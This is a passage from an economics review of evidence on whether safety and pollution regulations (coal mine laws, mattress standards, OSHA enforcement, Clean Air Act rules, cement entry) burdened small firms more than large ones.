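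Prices and costs give a rough idea of whether large mines earned less. The price of underground coal rose from $5.62 a ton in 1969 to $10.84 in 1973. General inflation explains a little over a dollar of that, leaving a rise of about $4. In a survey that Henderson cites, relatively large mines estimated that the law cost them roughly $2.00 to $3.50 a ton over the same period. They gained from the law if it caused more than about half of the $4 rise, using the low estimate, or nearly nine-tenths, using the high one. The law could have raised prices that much, but wages and the demand for fuel were changing too, and the mines had an obvious reason to exaggerate their costs.

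A lasting gain also requires that new large mines cannot open at similar cost. Henderson is inconsistent about this. He assumes, citing evidence, that the industry can expand without its costs rising when he estimates what the 1969 law cost the public. But when he explains why large operators would want the law, he assumes that more output means digging coal that is costlier to reach. Existing mines get a lasting gain only under the second assumption.

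The evidence from share prices is inconclusive. Shares in the listed coal companies did worse than the wider market would predict while Congress considered the 1966 law, even though that law strongly favoured large companies by raising their rivals' costs and barely affecting their own. Henderson could not explain why. The shares did better than predicted around the 1969 law, which imposed heavy costs on large mines as well. His sample had only four companies for the first law and three for the second, and he measured their returns over many months, so chance or unrelated news could have produced either result.

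The large operators' lobbying is clearer evidence of what they hoped for. They and the United Mine Workers supported the laws, while small non-union operators opposed them. In 1967 nearly all workers in underground mines with 50 or more employees belonged to the union, compared with a third in mines with 10 to 49. But the large operators objected to parts of the 1969 bill that would have cost them money. They argued for a looser dust limit and opposed the roof support requirements and some of the ventilation requirements. They strongly favoured abolishing the non-gassy category, which mattered mainly to small mines. Their lobbying is consistent with expecting to gain from some parts of the law and lose from others, but it doesn't show whether they gained overall.

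The evidence of a gain is stronger for the miners. By 1973 their average wage, after inflation, was about 4 per cent higher than Henderson would have expected from normal growth. The payment that unionised mines made into the union's welfare and retirement fund also doubled between 1971 and 1974, after almost twenty years at 40 cents per ton. Henderson attributed both increases to the 1969 law, which had strengthened the union by removing non-union competitors. If that is right, miners took part of whatever the large mines gained from higher prices, much as Bartel and Thomas suspected had happened in manufacturing.

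### Mattress fires and product recalls

Product safety rules can burden small manufacturers through testing, which is largely a fixed cost for each design. Since 1973 American mattress makers have had to show that a smouldering cigarette will not set their products alight.

Linneman (1979), in *A Case Study of the Impacts of Consumer Safety Regulation*, reported that the data "strongly indicate" a transfer of wealth from small mattress producers to large ones. This means that large producers gained in absolute terms, a stronger claim than most of the coal studies make. Linneman was much less certain about the mattress standard's overall effect. Depending on the assumptions, the added safety was worth between $1 million and $106 million, at a cost of at least $5 million to $66 million.

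Rubin, an economist who had worked at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, was more sceptical of such transfers in *Why Regulate Consumer Product Safety?* (1991). Rubin wrote that one study, which the article does not name, alleged that the agency's standards benefited large firms without offering evidence. Rubin found the idea plausible but expected the effect to be small, because most of the agency's actions cost firms very little.

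Recalls were the agency's most expensive activity for business, and they hurt large companies too. Rubin cites estimates that companies lost 5.4 to 6.9 per cent of their net worth when they had to recall a product, probably in part because recalls damaged their reputations. According to one study he mentions, Sears, then one of the country's largest retailers, lost the most. A recall raises one company's costs but not its rivals', so a large, well-known company has a good deal to lose from this kind of enforcement.

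A stricter standard that took effect in 2007 required mattresses to resist open flames. Insurance Journal (2007) described how Sealy, one of the largest makers, could test new materials quickly at its own test centre, which gave it an advantage over firms without one. But Sealy also hoped that flame-resistant foam and thread would get cheaper as more manufacturers bought them, and an independent flammability expert told the magazine that large manufacturers had been very willing to help smaller ones comply. If firms all buy the same special materials, and those get cheaper with volume, a large firm can do better when its rivals comply easily and stay in business. In the usual theory, by contrast, a large firm gains when its rivals' compliance costs rise.

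### Does OSHA still enforce its rules more heavily against small plants?

Bartel and Thomas found that OSHA made more inspections per worker in industries with small plants, but this difference had mostly disappeared by the end of the period they studied. In 1974, doubling an industry's average plant size was associated with about 31 per cent fewer inspections per worker. By 1978, it was associated with about 5 per cent fewer.

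Even the 1974 figure partly reflects counting inspections per worker. If every plant had the same chance of a visit, doubling plant size would halve inspections per worker. The actual drop was smaller, so a large plant was probably more likely to be inspected than a small one. A small firm can therefore face more inspections per worker and still be more likely to avoid inspection entirely.

More recently, Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, linked OSHA records to census data for about 16,400 plants first inspected between 2000 and 2015. The study covers only inspections that OSHA planned itself, excluding those that followed a complaint or an accident. It compares plants that OSHA fined with similar plants in the same state and industry that OSHA inspected in the same year but did not fine.

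The fined plants belonged to smaller companies, which typically had about 47 workers in all, compared with 70 for the companies that owned unfined plants. The plants themselves were about the same size. A typical fined plant had about 23 workers and a typical unfined one had 22. Smaller companies may have broken more rules, perhaps because they had no specialist safety staff, or inspectors may have treated them more harshly. Watson's comparison cannot separate these explanations or show whether small plants were more likely to be inspected.

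The effect on closures depended on the size of the fine. About 1 per cent of plants close in an average year. Relative to unfined plants, the yearly chance of closing fell by about half a percentage point among plants fined less than $100 per worker and rose by 0.7 points among those with higher fines. Neither result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the second could easily be chance. A separate year-by-year analysis shows the same pattern more strongly.

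Watson suggests that low fines tend to go with cheap repairs that a manager had overlooked and that pay for themselves. For example, the average fine was $12 per worker for lead violations, where protection may require little more than clean clothing, but $6,500 for methylene chloride, a solvent that requires expensive air filtration. If Watson is right, enforcing a safety rule sometimes directly benefits the firm, a possibility that the theory of raising rivals' costs usually leaves out.

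These results would suggest a heavier burden on small plants if small plants received higher fines per worker. A fine of $5,000, which is about the average, comes to $100 per worker in a plant with 50 workers and $500 in a plant with 10. OSHA partly offsets this by considering business size and the number of workers exposed when it sets a fine. Watson sorted plants by fine per worker, not by size, so the study does not show whether the same enforcement is more likely to close a small plant than a large one.

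OSHA inspects fewer than 1 per cent of the more than 8 million workplaces under its authority each year. The cost of a safety rule to a typical small firm therefore depends much more on whether the owner chooses to comply than on the fines. A small firm that ignores an expensive rule can even undercut a large competitor that obeys it, at least until OSHA inspects the small firm.

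## Did pollution rules burden small plants more than large ones?

Small American factories have generally spent less on pollution control, per dollar of output, than large factories in the same industry. But in the industries where pollution control cost most, small plants lost a good deal of business to larger ones soon after Congress passed the clean air and clean water laws of 1970 and 1972. Economists have argued since the 1980s about which of these facts better reflects the burden on small plants. The two are compatible because the spending figures exclude plants that closed or never opened.

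### Fewer and larger plants

The argument began with Peter Pashigian, an economist at the University of Chicago, who published *The Effect of Environmental Regulation on Optimal Plant Size and Factor Shares* (1984) and a less technical article, *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*. He ranked manufacturing industries by pollution-control spending as a share of value added (sales minus the cost of purchased materials). The twenty highest, including copper smelting, oil refining, pulp mills and cement, spent an average of 4.67 per cent, while the twenty lowest, including jewellery and newspapers, spent less than 0.1 per cent.

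Pashigian then compared how these industries changed in the first years of the new laws and in a period before them, using a wider sample of 220 industries as a further check:

| | 1963–67 | 1972–77 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plants, high-cost industries | +9.3% | −5.9% |
| Value added per plant, high-cost industries | +24.0% | +105.9% |
| Value added per plant, 220 industries | +33.5% | +54.5% |
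| Total value added, high-cost industries | +32.7% | +84.6% |
| Total value added, 220 industries | +35.7% | +60.2% |

Before the laws, the high-cost industries were adding plants faster than other industries, and their plants were growing more slowly. After 1972 both patterns reversed. The fall in plant numbers is especially odd because these industries were expanding, and expanding industries usually open plants. The number of companies is weaker evidence because it was already falling in the 1960s.

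The doubling in plant size overstates the change. The figures appear to be in current dollars, and the prices of oil, metals and fertiliser rose sharply in the middle of the period. Compared with the wider sample, roughly half of the extra growth in value added per plant came from faster growth in the industries' total value added, and the other half came from having fewer plants.

Market shares avoid this problem because they compare plants that sell the same products at similar prices. Pashigian divided each industry's plants into small, medium and large, setting the boundaries so that small plants had 25 per cent of the market in 1958. In the high-cost industries, small plants' share grew steadily to 30.2 per cent in 1972. By 1977 it had fallen back to 25.0 per cent, even though small plants in the low-cost industries gained market share over the same five years.

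The oil crisis does not appear to explain this, although it hit the same industries at the same time as the pollution laws. Energy purchases came to 28 per cent of value added in the high-cost industries, against 7 per cent in the wider sample. Pashigian's regression on the 220 industries controlled for energy prices, market growth and OSHA's safety rules. Industries whose energy costs rose more had moved towards smaller plants, so energy prices had, if anything, made the effect of pollution control look smaller. OSHA's rules mattered less, and the direction of their effect was unclear.

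Pashigian estimated from the regression that small plants would have had about 32 per cent of the market in 1977 without environmental regulation. That is seven percentage points more than their actual share, and almost exactly what they would have had if the trend from 1958 to 1972 had continued. Medium-sized plants gained about four of the seven points and large plants about three.

Results varied widely around the average. After 1972, small plants lost market share in twelve of the twenty high-cost industries and kept or gained share in the other eight. Twenty coin tosses would produce twelve or more heads about a quarter of the time. The result is more persuasive when compared with the earlier period, when small plants lost share in only seven of the same industries, but twenty industries over five years is still a small sample.

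### Evans's objection

Evans (1986), in *The Differential Effect of Regulation across Plant Size*, argued that industry averages were a poor guide to how regulation affected individual plants. Pashigian inferred that small plants had the heavier burden because they lost ground in industries that spent a lot on pollution control, but he had no data on what small plants themselves spent. Bartel and Thomas's work on safety penalties has the same weakness.

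Evans obtained more detailed Census Bureau figures for 1978 to 1981, which gave the average cost per employee of running pollution controls at plants with fewer than 100 workers, 100 to 499, and 500 or more. The cost per employee rose with plant size in 375 of 403 industries, and the increase was statistically significant in 214 of them. If compliance had been cheaper for large plants, the cost per employee should have fallen with size.

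Cost per employee exaggerates the burden on large plants if they use more machinery and so produce more per worker. If two plants each spend 1 per cent of their revenue on pollution control, the one that makes $100,000 of goods per worker spends $1,000 per worker, while the one that makes $50,000 spends $500. Evans's figures alone therefore can't show that large plants gave up a larger share of their revenue, but they make it hard to argue that small plants gave up a share several times as large.

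Pashigian responded in *Reply to Evans* (1986), in the same issue of the *Journal of Law and Economics*, but the exchange did not settle the dispute. Evans had measured what operating plants spent, while Pashigian had measured how many plants were operating and how much they sold.

Millimet (2003) later compared states as well as industries and found a pattern like Pashigian's. According to Becker and colleagues' summary, the most efficient plant size in sectors with high pollution-control costs was larger in states with stricter environmental rules. Comparing states deals with some of the doubts about the 1970s evidence, because a change in the world price of oil or copper affects an industry in every state. But the sectors were very broad, and the cause could run the other way if states adopted strict rules because they had many large polluting plants.

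### What plants reported spending

Unlike Evans and Pashigian, Becker and colleagues had records for individual plants. They matched the Census Bureau's surveys of pollution-control spending to its data on plants' output, workforce and location. This gave them 321,526 observations, each covering one plant in one year, from 21 surveys between 1974 and 2005. They measured abatement cost intensity, which is spending on pollution control per dollar of output. The spending covers air, water and solid waste, and includes wages, materials, energy, contractors and the depreciation of equipment. They compared plants of different sizes after adjusting for industry, state and year.

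The main difficulty was how to treat plants that reported spending nothing. Some of these zeros must be real, but others may be mistakes. The Census Bureau collected the figures in thousands of dollars, so a plant that spent less than $500 would have rounded its answer to zero. Becker and colleagues also suggest that the Bureau may have checked doubtful answers mainly at large plants, which affect the national totals most.

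Becker and colleagues used two statistical methods that make opposite assumptions about plants that reported zero spending. The two-part model accepts every zero as true. It estimates the chance that a plant spends anything and the amount spent by plants that do, then multiplies the two. The Heckman selection model assumes that every zero hides a cost that would have come to light if regulators or the Census Bureau had looked harder. It predicts this cost from the plants that did report spending, adjusting for ways the two groups may differ. Becker and colleagues expected the truth to lie between the two models' estimates.

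They also dropped 628 observations in which spending came to more than 15 per cent of output, which seemed implausible. About half of these came from the smallest plants. The results, in extra dollars of spending per $1,000 of output compared with plants of under 50 workers, were:

| Workers | Plants reporting no spending | Extra spending if the zeros are true | Extra spending if the zeros conceal costs |
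|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 51% | – | – |
| 50–99 | 31% | −$0.05 | $0.48 |
| 100–249 | 21% | $0.35 | $1.33 |
| 250–499 | 14% | $0.78 | $2.44 |
| 500–999 | 9% | $1.24 | $3.60 |
| 1,000 or more | 5% | $1.91 | $5.49 |

Plants with at least 1,000 workers spent between $1.91 and $5.49 more per $1,000 of output than the smallest plants. These differences are small, at about 0.19 to 0.55 per cent of revenue. The higher estimate is less reliable because it comes from the Heckman method, which works best with a variable that affects whether a plant reports spending but not how much it spends. Becker and colleagues had no such variable, so their estimate depends on the assumed mathematical form of the model.

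Small plants have a lower average in the table only because far fewer of them spent anything. Among plants that did spend, the smallest spent the most per dollar of output. In the full sample, those with 100 to 249 workers spent about 27 per cent less than the smallest, and those with 1,000 or more spent about 13 per cent less. For example, if 49 per cent of small plants spend $6 per $1,000 of output and the rest spend nothing, the average for all small plants is $2.94. If 95 per cent of large plants spend 13 per cent less, or $5.22, and the rest spend nothing, the average for all large plants is $4.96.

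A small manufacturer that has to treat its waste may therefore pay more per dollar of sales than its big competitors, although small manufacturers as a group pay less. The implausible entries probably account for some of the higher cost among small manufacturers that treat waste, but fixed costs, such as an environmental engineer's salary or a consulting firm's fees, would also raise their cost per dollar of sales.

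Part of the gap between large and small plants also reflects ownership and age. Plants owned by multi-plant companies are more likely to spend money on pollution control, and they spend more on it, perhaps because the company has a reputation to protect. Older plants also spend more. After Becker and colleagues adjusted for both factors, the largest plants' extra spending fell to between $1.34 and $4.41 per $1,000 of output. If the reported zeros are true, plants with 50 to 99 workers spent $0.36 less per $1,000 of output than plants with fewer than 50, after the same adjustment. The smallest plants may therefore have been at some disadvantage to slightly larger ones, though not to the largest.

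Companies with several plants are generally larger than those with only one, so the ownership results indicate that larger firms, as well as larger plants, had higher abatement cost intensity.

The smallest plants are nearly absent from the data. After 1976, the Census Bureau excluded from the survey plants it thought had fewer than 20 workers, in every year except 1999. These plants made up about two-thirds of all manufacturing plants in 1977. In the 1999 survey, they accounted for 3.0 per cent of pollution-control spending and 5.1 per cent of value added, so including them would probably not have overturned the result.

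### Exemptions, enforcement or cleaner production?

Becker and colleagues concluded that small plants benefited from exemptions, lighter enforcement or both, and that these outweighed any advantage large plants had in complying. Many pollution rules do treat "major" sources, usually defined by how much they emit, more strictly than "minor" ones. But Becker and colleagues inferred the exemptions and lighter enforcement from the spending figures, without measuring which rules applied to each plant or how often inspectors came.

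Splitting abatement cost intensity into two parts helps to show what the inference requires:

spending per dollar of output = cost per ton of pollution removed × tons removed per dollar of output

Large plants tend to pay less per ton of pollution removed. Hartman, Wheeler and Singh (1997), cited by Becker and colleagues, found some evidence that removing air pollution costs less per ton when a plant removes more of it. *Issue in pollution control* (1981), which examined 30 pulp and paper mills in Wisconsin and Michigan, also linked more intensive pollution control with greater economies of scale. If large plants pay less per ton but more per dollar of output, they must be removing more tons per dollar of output.

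Large plants might spend proportionately more on pollution control because the law or inspectors require more of them, as Becker and colleagues believe. They might also simply have more pollution to remove. A large paper mill may make its own pulp, a polluting process, while a small one buys it. Adjusting for industry removes some of these differences, but plants in the same census category can still use different processes. To the extent that small plants were cleaner to begin with, their low spending is not evidence of favourable treatment.

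In earlier work on the Clean Air Act, Becker found that spending was disproportionately high at large plants for some pollutants and at small plants for others. In the 2013 study, however, spending per dollar of output rose with plant size for each of air pollution, water pollution and solid waste.

Exempting small plants can make economic sense even if it gives them a competitive advantage. If a ton of pollution costs $500 to remove at a small plant and $100 at a large one, a regulator can get the same improvement in air quality for less money by requiring larger cuts from the large plant. Economists call setting different rules for plants of different sizes "tiering", and Evans worked on the theory of it before examining Pashigian's results.

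### The fivefold estimate

*The Impact of Regulatory Costs on Small Firms* (Crain and Crain, 2010) gives the best-known American estimate. It estimated that environmental rules cost firms with fewer than 20 employees $4,101 per employee each year, compared with $883 for firms with 500 or more. The Office of Advocacy of the US Small Business Administration, which represents small firms' interests inside the government, commissioned the study.

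The estimate comes from a regression on 208 averages from 1992, each for one type of manufacturing in one state. Leaving out a constant and an adjustment for industry, the equation was:

log(cost per employee) = −0.431 × log(employees per firm) + 0.698 × log(sales)

Crain and Crain interpreted the negative coefficient as the effect of firm size, which would mean that a firm with ten times as many employees pays 63 per cent less per employee. The coefficient was not quite significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

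But sales also measure firm size, and their coefficient is positive and larger. The 63 per cent saving applies only to a firm with ten times the employees and no more sales. If its sales are also ten times as large, the equation predicts it would pay about 85 per cent more per employee. The coefficient of −0.431 gives a nearly fivefold difference only if the large firms in the calculation had about 35 times as many employees as the small ones. If they also had 35 times the sales, they would pay roughly 2.6 times as much per employee, which is the direction Evans found.

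According to Becker and colleagues, Winston Harrington criticized the 2001 version of the study for "cherry-picking" the employment coefficient while ignoring the one on sales, and called the claim of economies of scale in pollution control "utterly without foundation". Harrington's *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) judged the 2005 version "deeply problematic". Crain and Crain still used the same regression in 2010.

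They also extrapolated far beyond the data, applying the ratio between small and large manufacturers' costs to the entire economy, including shops, offices and farms. Spending on pollution control made up only about a quarter of the environmental costs they divided between firms. They used figures from 1992, saying the Census Bureau no longer collected such data, although it had repeated the survey for 1999 and 2005.

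The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations* (2011) found a separate problem with how Crain and Crain calculated the total cost of environmental rules. They reached $281 billion a year by adding estimates from academic studies, some more than 30 years old, to forecasts that agencies made before issuing their rules. Where an agency gave a range, they used only the highest figure. This inflates the cost per employee for firms of every size, but it does not affect the ratio between small and large firms, which depends on the regression.

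Crain and Crain's most quoted finding about small business is that federal rules of all kinds cost small firms 36 per cent more per employee than large ones, $10,585 against $7,755. Without the environmental figures, the totals are about $6,480 for small firms and $6,870 for large ones. The small firms' entire disadvantage therefore comes from the environmental figures, which were produced by the one regression that Harrington criticised.

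The Office of Advocacy later distanced itself from how people had used the study, complaining that "certain theoretical estimates of costs have been presented publicly as verifiable facts" (quoted in Shapiro 2013, *The SBA's Office of Advocacy Criticism of Its 'Crain and Crain' Report*). Shapiro, a long-standing critic of the study, thought this referred mainly to the study's $1.75 trillion estimate for the cost of all federal regulation.

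### How small plants could spend less and lose more

Pashigian's findings conflict with those of Becker and colleagues even without the fivefold estimate. Much of the conflict may come from survivorship bias, because spending surveys cover only plants that are open.

Surveys of compliance spending can understate a rule's burden on small plants because they leave out plants that closed. In a hypothetical industry with ten small plants of equal output, a new rule would cost six of them $4 per $1,000 of output for minor changes. The other four would need a new treatment system costing $30 per $1,000, so they close. Large plants comply for $8 per $1,000. A survey the next year finds that small plants spend half as much as large ones per dollar of output, but the rule would have cost the original ten an average of $14.40 per $1,000.

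Becker and colleagues did not restrict their data to plants that stayed open throughout, so a plant that closed in 1980 could appear in the surveys of the 1970s. But the surveys still miss some of the cost of the rules, because a plant that closed to avoid buying a treatment system never reported what the system would have cost.

Plants that never opened are also missing. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that rules are often stricter for new plants and often require expensive equipment. This could deter small newcomers even if existing small plants have no disadvantage. In India, *Environmental regulation and firm size* found that smaller firms entered when authorities cut a high regulatory burden to an intermediate one.

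Pashigian's estimate implies that small plants in high-cost industries lost about 22 per cent of the output they would otherwise have had, since 7 is about 22 per cent of 32. If plants that closed or never opened would have produced all of that output, compliance at those plants would have had to cost $9 to $25 more per $1,000 of output than at surviving small plants for small and large plants to have equal average costs. A larger difference would reverse the result. Extra costs of this size are plausible in copper smelting or pulp-making, but not in most of manufacturing. The calculation is rough because it combines Pashigian's figures for twenty dirty industries with a spending gap for all of manufacturing, and because surviving small plants may have lost some of the market share themselves.

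That difference in coverage could explain some of the disagreement. Paper, chemicals, metals, and oil and coal products accounted for 63 per cent of all spending on pollution control in both 1974 and 2005. Becker and colleagues adjusted for each industry's average spending, but they estimated one relationship between size and spending for all of manufacturing. They suggested repeating the analysis for these four sectors separately. Fixed costs may well matter more there than in industries where pollution control involves little more than paying for waste collection.

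"Small" also has a different meaning in each study. Becker and colleagues' smallest plants have fewer than 50 workers. Pashigian's small plants are small only relative to others in their industry, and the average plant in the high-cost group had value added of $16.7 million in 1977. Assuming $50,000 per worker, that is more than 300 workers. Many of the plants that lost market share in Pashigian's data might therefore count as medium-sized in the later study, too big for the exemptions but not big enough to spread the cost of a treatment system.

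Becker and colleagues counted the price of equipment as it depreciated, but plant owners had to pay for it at the start. A company that can borrow cheaply may hardly notice the difference. A small plant whose owner can't get a loan may have to close, even if the yearly cost looks manageable.

Even a plant with low compliance costs may be unable to afford them. Suppose that, per $1,000 of sales, a small plant earns $5 of profit and a rule costs it $6. It has to close unless prices rise, while a large plant that earns $50 can pay $10 and stay open. High running costs can matter more than high clean-up costs, as with Leone and Jackson's tissue mills. Pashigian's evidence would then be the better guide to which plants lost business, and Becker and colleagues' to which paid more to comply.

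### Did large plants profit?

Pashigian's study showed that regulation gave large plants an advantage relative to small ones. Pashigian did not claim that large plants became more profitable, and wrote that the study could not settle whether regulation had harmed them too. But Pashigian thought the owners of large plants had at least gained some compensation for their costs, because small plants had stopped taking their customers. Heyes's survey *Is environmental regulation bad for competition?* (2009) likewise concluded that environmental rules can favour large firms over small ones and raise concentration.

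The results of Becker and colleagues make it less likely that large plants gained in absolute terms. If large plants spend more on compliance per dollar of output than their surviving rivals, those rivals' compliance costs are unlikely to raise the price enough to offset the large plants' own. For large plants to gain, the price has to rise for some other reason, such as the closure of plants that could not afford to comply or the higher cost of building new ones.

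One of Pashigian's figures is consistent with such a gain. Between 1972 and 1977, pay as a share of value added fell by 12.2 per cent in the high-cost industries, compared with 6.6 per cent in the wider sample, so the owners' share must have grown. Pashigian offered two explanations. Strict standards for new plants may have let existing ones charge more, or pollution control may have required more machinery, in which case the owners' larger share would pay for the machinery and not be extra profit. The jump in commodity prices would also have raised the owners' share, even without regulation.

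*Opening the Brown Box* (2024), a more recent study, found that manufacturers subject to emission caps maintained their profitability, partly by making more of their higher-margin products. This evidence also does not show that the regulated firms gained. Across the affected industries, markups rose and fewer new businesses started.

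## Did pollution rules keep new competitors out?

American clean air rules discouraged companies from opening plants in some industries and places. In the cement industry, this probably made established firms richer. The estimate for cement is the strongest evidence so far that an environmental rule left a large established firm better off than it would have been without the rule. But it comes from one model of one industry and falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

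A rule that makes it more expensive to open a plant can raise the price of what it makes without raising existing plants' costs. Suppose a plant that makes 1 million tons a year costs $100 million to build, and investors want a return of 10 per cent a year. They will build only if they expect the price to exceed running costs by at least $10 a ton. If a rule adds $10 million to the cost of building, they will wait until they expect a margin of $11. An exempt existing plant can then earn up to $1 a ton more, or $1 million a year for a plant of that size and $50,000 for one that makes 50,000 tons. Neither gains if nobody would have built a new plant anyway, or if imports hold the price down.

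### Stricter rules for new plants

The US Clean Air Act raises the cost of entry mainly through standards that apply only to new plants. Some are national standards for particular industries. Since 1978, others have depended on whether a county's air meets national limits. Becker and Henderson (2001), in *Costs of Air Quality Regulation*, describe the equipment that the law requires in each case:

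| | County that fails the limits | County that meets the limits |
|---|---|---|
| New plants | The cleanest equipment available, whatever it costs | Large plants: the best available equipment, taking cost into account. Small plants: no requirement |
| Existing plants | Affordable improvements, usually simple retrofits | No requirement |

A "large" plant was originally one that could emit more than 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. Existing plants lose their grandfathered status when the owner replaces or substantially expands the equipment. To enter a county that fails the limits, a newcomer may also have to buy "offsets", which means paying an existing plant to pollute less.

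Permits added further costs. Becker and Henderson (1997), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries*, interviewed officials and plant managers in Rhode Island and learned that negotiations over a major plant could involve almost weekly meetings for two years. Companies responded by building more at the start to avoid negotiating again for each expansion. In counties that failed to meet the air quality limits, new plants started out 25 to 70 per cent larger than elsewhere, although the difference disappeared within ten years. A newcomer therefore had to risk more money before it knew whether the plant would succeed.

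Grandfathering also harms the environment, because it gives owners a reason to keep old equipment running. Becker and Henderson concluded in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* that it contributed to pollution.

The requirement for large new plants in cleaner counties is part of the Prevention of Significant Deterioration programme, which aims to stop clean air from getting much worse. Judge Wright, in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*, traced the programme to a 1972 court order that an evenly split Supreme Court left in place in 1973. The critics John Evans and Donald van der Vaart have called it essentially a scheme to hinder growth in the Sun Belt, the country's fast-growing south. Oren (2018), in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration*, replied that the programme has flaws but helps to protect national parks and prevent local concentrations of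 pollution. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a limit on new pollution protects a park and also makes it harder to build a factory nearby.

Maloney and McCormick tested this programme with an event study in the same 1982 article as their cotton dust study. They argued that clean air is a shared resource and that restricting access to it can enrich the producers who already use it, and they presented the share prices as evidence. The theory fits this programme better than it fits the cotton dust rule, because a limit on new pollution does restrict entry. But when the courts ruled in 1972 and 1973, the EPA had not yet written the regulations, so investors could only guess which companies would have to pay. Another reason to be cautious about the pollution result is that the cotton dust result disappeared when Hughes and colleagues used more exact dates.

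Loosening a standard for new plants exposes existing plants to more competition. Reilly (2026) reports in *EPA scales back power plant standards amid AI push* that in January 2026 the EPA greatly weakened the limits on nitrogen oxides from new gas-fired power plants.

### Where companies stopped opening plants

Becker and Henderson used the differences between counties to measure the effect on entry. They followed plants from 1963 to 1992 in four industries that emit the chemicals behind ground-level ozone, a major component of smog. The industries were organic chemicals, metal containers, plastic products and wooden furniture.

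Becker and Henderson looked at how plant openings in each county changed once the stricter rules applied, and compared this with changes in counties that met the ozone limit. A simple count of plants would have misled them. Many counties exceed the limit because they are good places to run a factory, so they have plenty of plants despite the rules.

They reported that failing the limit reduced openings by 26 to 45 per cent, depending on the industry. They read these percentages from their model's coefficients, and the exact conversion gives about 23 to 36 per cent. The effect was largest in organic chemicals, the industry with the biggest plants. It also generally appeared earlier among multi-plant companies' plants than among the smaller plants of single-plant firms. This timing suggests regulation was the cause, because regulators dealt with the largest plants first.

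Some of these plants opened in other counties instead, so comparing counties makes the effect on competition look larger than it was. Suppose ten plants would have opened in each of two counties, but the rules cause three to move from the first to the second. The first county then gets seven plants and the second gets thirteen. The first has 46 per cent fewer openings than the second, but an incumbent that sells nationwide still faces twenty new competitors.

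Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2025) revisit the question in *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, using confidential census data to measure how much production moves to areas without the stricter rules. They point out that this "leakage" complicates the earlier estimates because it also affects the comparison areas.

Becker and Henderson found that failing the ozone limit raised average production costs in organic chemicals by 17.7 per cent for plants under five years old and 10.4 per cent for those at least ten years old. The seven-point difference is a rough measure of how far the rules favoured established plants. In plastics, costs rose more for old plants (11.2 per cent) than for young ones (4.3 per cent), but those estimates are less precise.

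The oldest chemical plants, built before 1968, had about 11 per cent more equipment in counties that exceeded the limit than in counties that met it. Becker and Henderson suggested that grandfathering and the departure of competitors had left these plants with more customers, but they had no data on profits. Older plants' costs were still about 10 per cent higher in these counties, so the price would have had to rise by more than that for the plants to make more profit on each unit. Such a rise is unlikely for a chemical that competitors could make more cheaply in the next state.

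Becker and Henderson also reported that existing plants in counties that failed to meet the pollution limit became more likely to survive. But most of the survival estimates in their 1997 paper were not statistically significant, and they called them disappointing.

### Did small newcomers have the hardest time?

Dean, Brown and Stango (2000), in *Environmental Regulation as a Barrier to the Formation of Small Manufacturing Establishments*, compared 170 manufacturing industries over ten years. Companies opened fewer small plants in industries with more intensive environmental regulation, but the study found no effect on openings of large plants. Dean and colleagues concluded that the rules gave small entrants higher costs per unit.

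An earlier report for the Small Business Administration, *Pollution Regulation as a Barrier to the Formation of Small Manufacturing Establishments* (Dean, 1994), examined how this happened in 202 industries in 1977, 1982 and 1987. In 1977 the whole effect came from an increase in the smallest size at which a plant could operate efficiently. By the 1980s that increase explained only part of the effect. Dean attributed the rest to other difficulties, such as running a more complicated business and obtaining sites and permits.

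Both studies compare industries that differ in many ways besides pollution. For instance, heavily polluting industries tend to need expensive machinery, which could discourage small newcomers under any rules. Dean's models partly accounted for efficient plant size, but comparing industries cannot rule out every such difference as an explanation.

Even if regulation caused the shortage of small newcomers, large incumbents did not necessarily profit from it, because new large plants could still open and hold prices down. So the result is better evidence that regulation favoured large plants over small ones than that it made large plants better off.

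Becker and Henderson found that smaller firms gained share from larger ones in some industries. Among makers of metal containers, multi-plant companies opened 106 plants between 1967 and 1972, but 45 between 1987 and 1992. Single-plant firms, which are usually much smaller, opened 71 in the first period and 72 in the second. The multi-plant companies' share of all plants fell from 76 per cent in 1972 to 65 per cent in 1992.

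Becker and Henderson's explanation is that regulators concentrated on large plants. In Rhode Island, inspectors visited small plants once or twice a decade, if at all. Small new plants in counties that met the pollution limit also did not have to follow any equipment standard. Both the rules and their enforcement therefore favoured small firms.

The advantage did not always last. In organic chemicals, the number of plants opened by single-plant firms rose from 111 in 1967–72 to 176 in 1977–82. Becker and Henderson thought many of the owners were testing whether they could escape regulation. Most of these plants soon closed, and by 1992 single-plant firms had about the same share of the industry's plants as in 1972. Becker and Henderson admitted that attributing such national trends to regulation was partly "an exercise in persuasion", since other things changed over the same years.

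The two sets of results may differ because they cover different industries. A furniture or container factory can be small enough to avoid regulators' attention. In an industry such as pulp-making, even a fairly small plant may pollute enough to need a full permit and expensive equipment. Dean and colleagues' broader sample includes both kinds of industry, so its average could show a disadvantage for small newcomers even though small firms did well in a few industries.

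### What happened to entry in the cement industry

Unlike the county studies, *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) estimates profits. It covers American makers of Portland cement, the powder that binds concrete.

Cement is heavy and cheap, so companies sell most of it nearby. In the late 1990s it sold for about $75 a ton, and shipping it 500 miles or more cost about $26 a ton. Ryan divided the country into 27 regional markets, and the median market had four firms. In a market that small, one newcomer can noticeably affect the price.

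In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, adding two requirements that soon affected cement makers. Existing plants had to obtain operating permits, which the industry estimated would cost $5 million to $10 million. Companies building a new plant also had to pay for environmental studies and certification, which added roughly another $5 million to $10 million. The EPA took twelve years to issue final limits for the newly regulated pollutants, so the law did not change the cost of making a ton of cement during the years Ryan studied, 1980 to 1999. The delay made it possible to study the cost of entry separately from running costs.

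Companies opened 15 plants in the years before the amendments and four in the years after. Closures fell even more sharply, from 51 to six. Existing companies may have been less willing to close plants because they expected fewer competitors, but the industry may also have already closed most of its worst plants by 1990.

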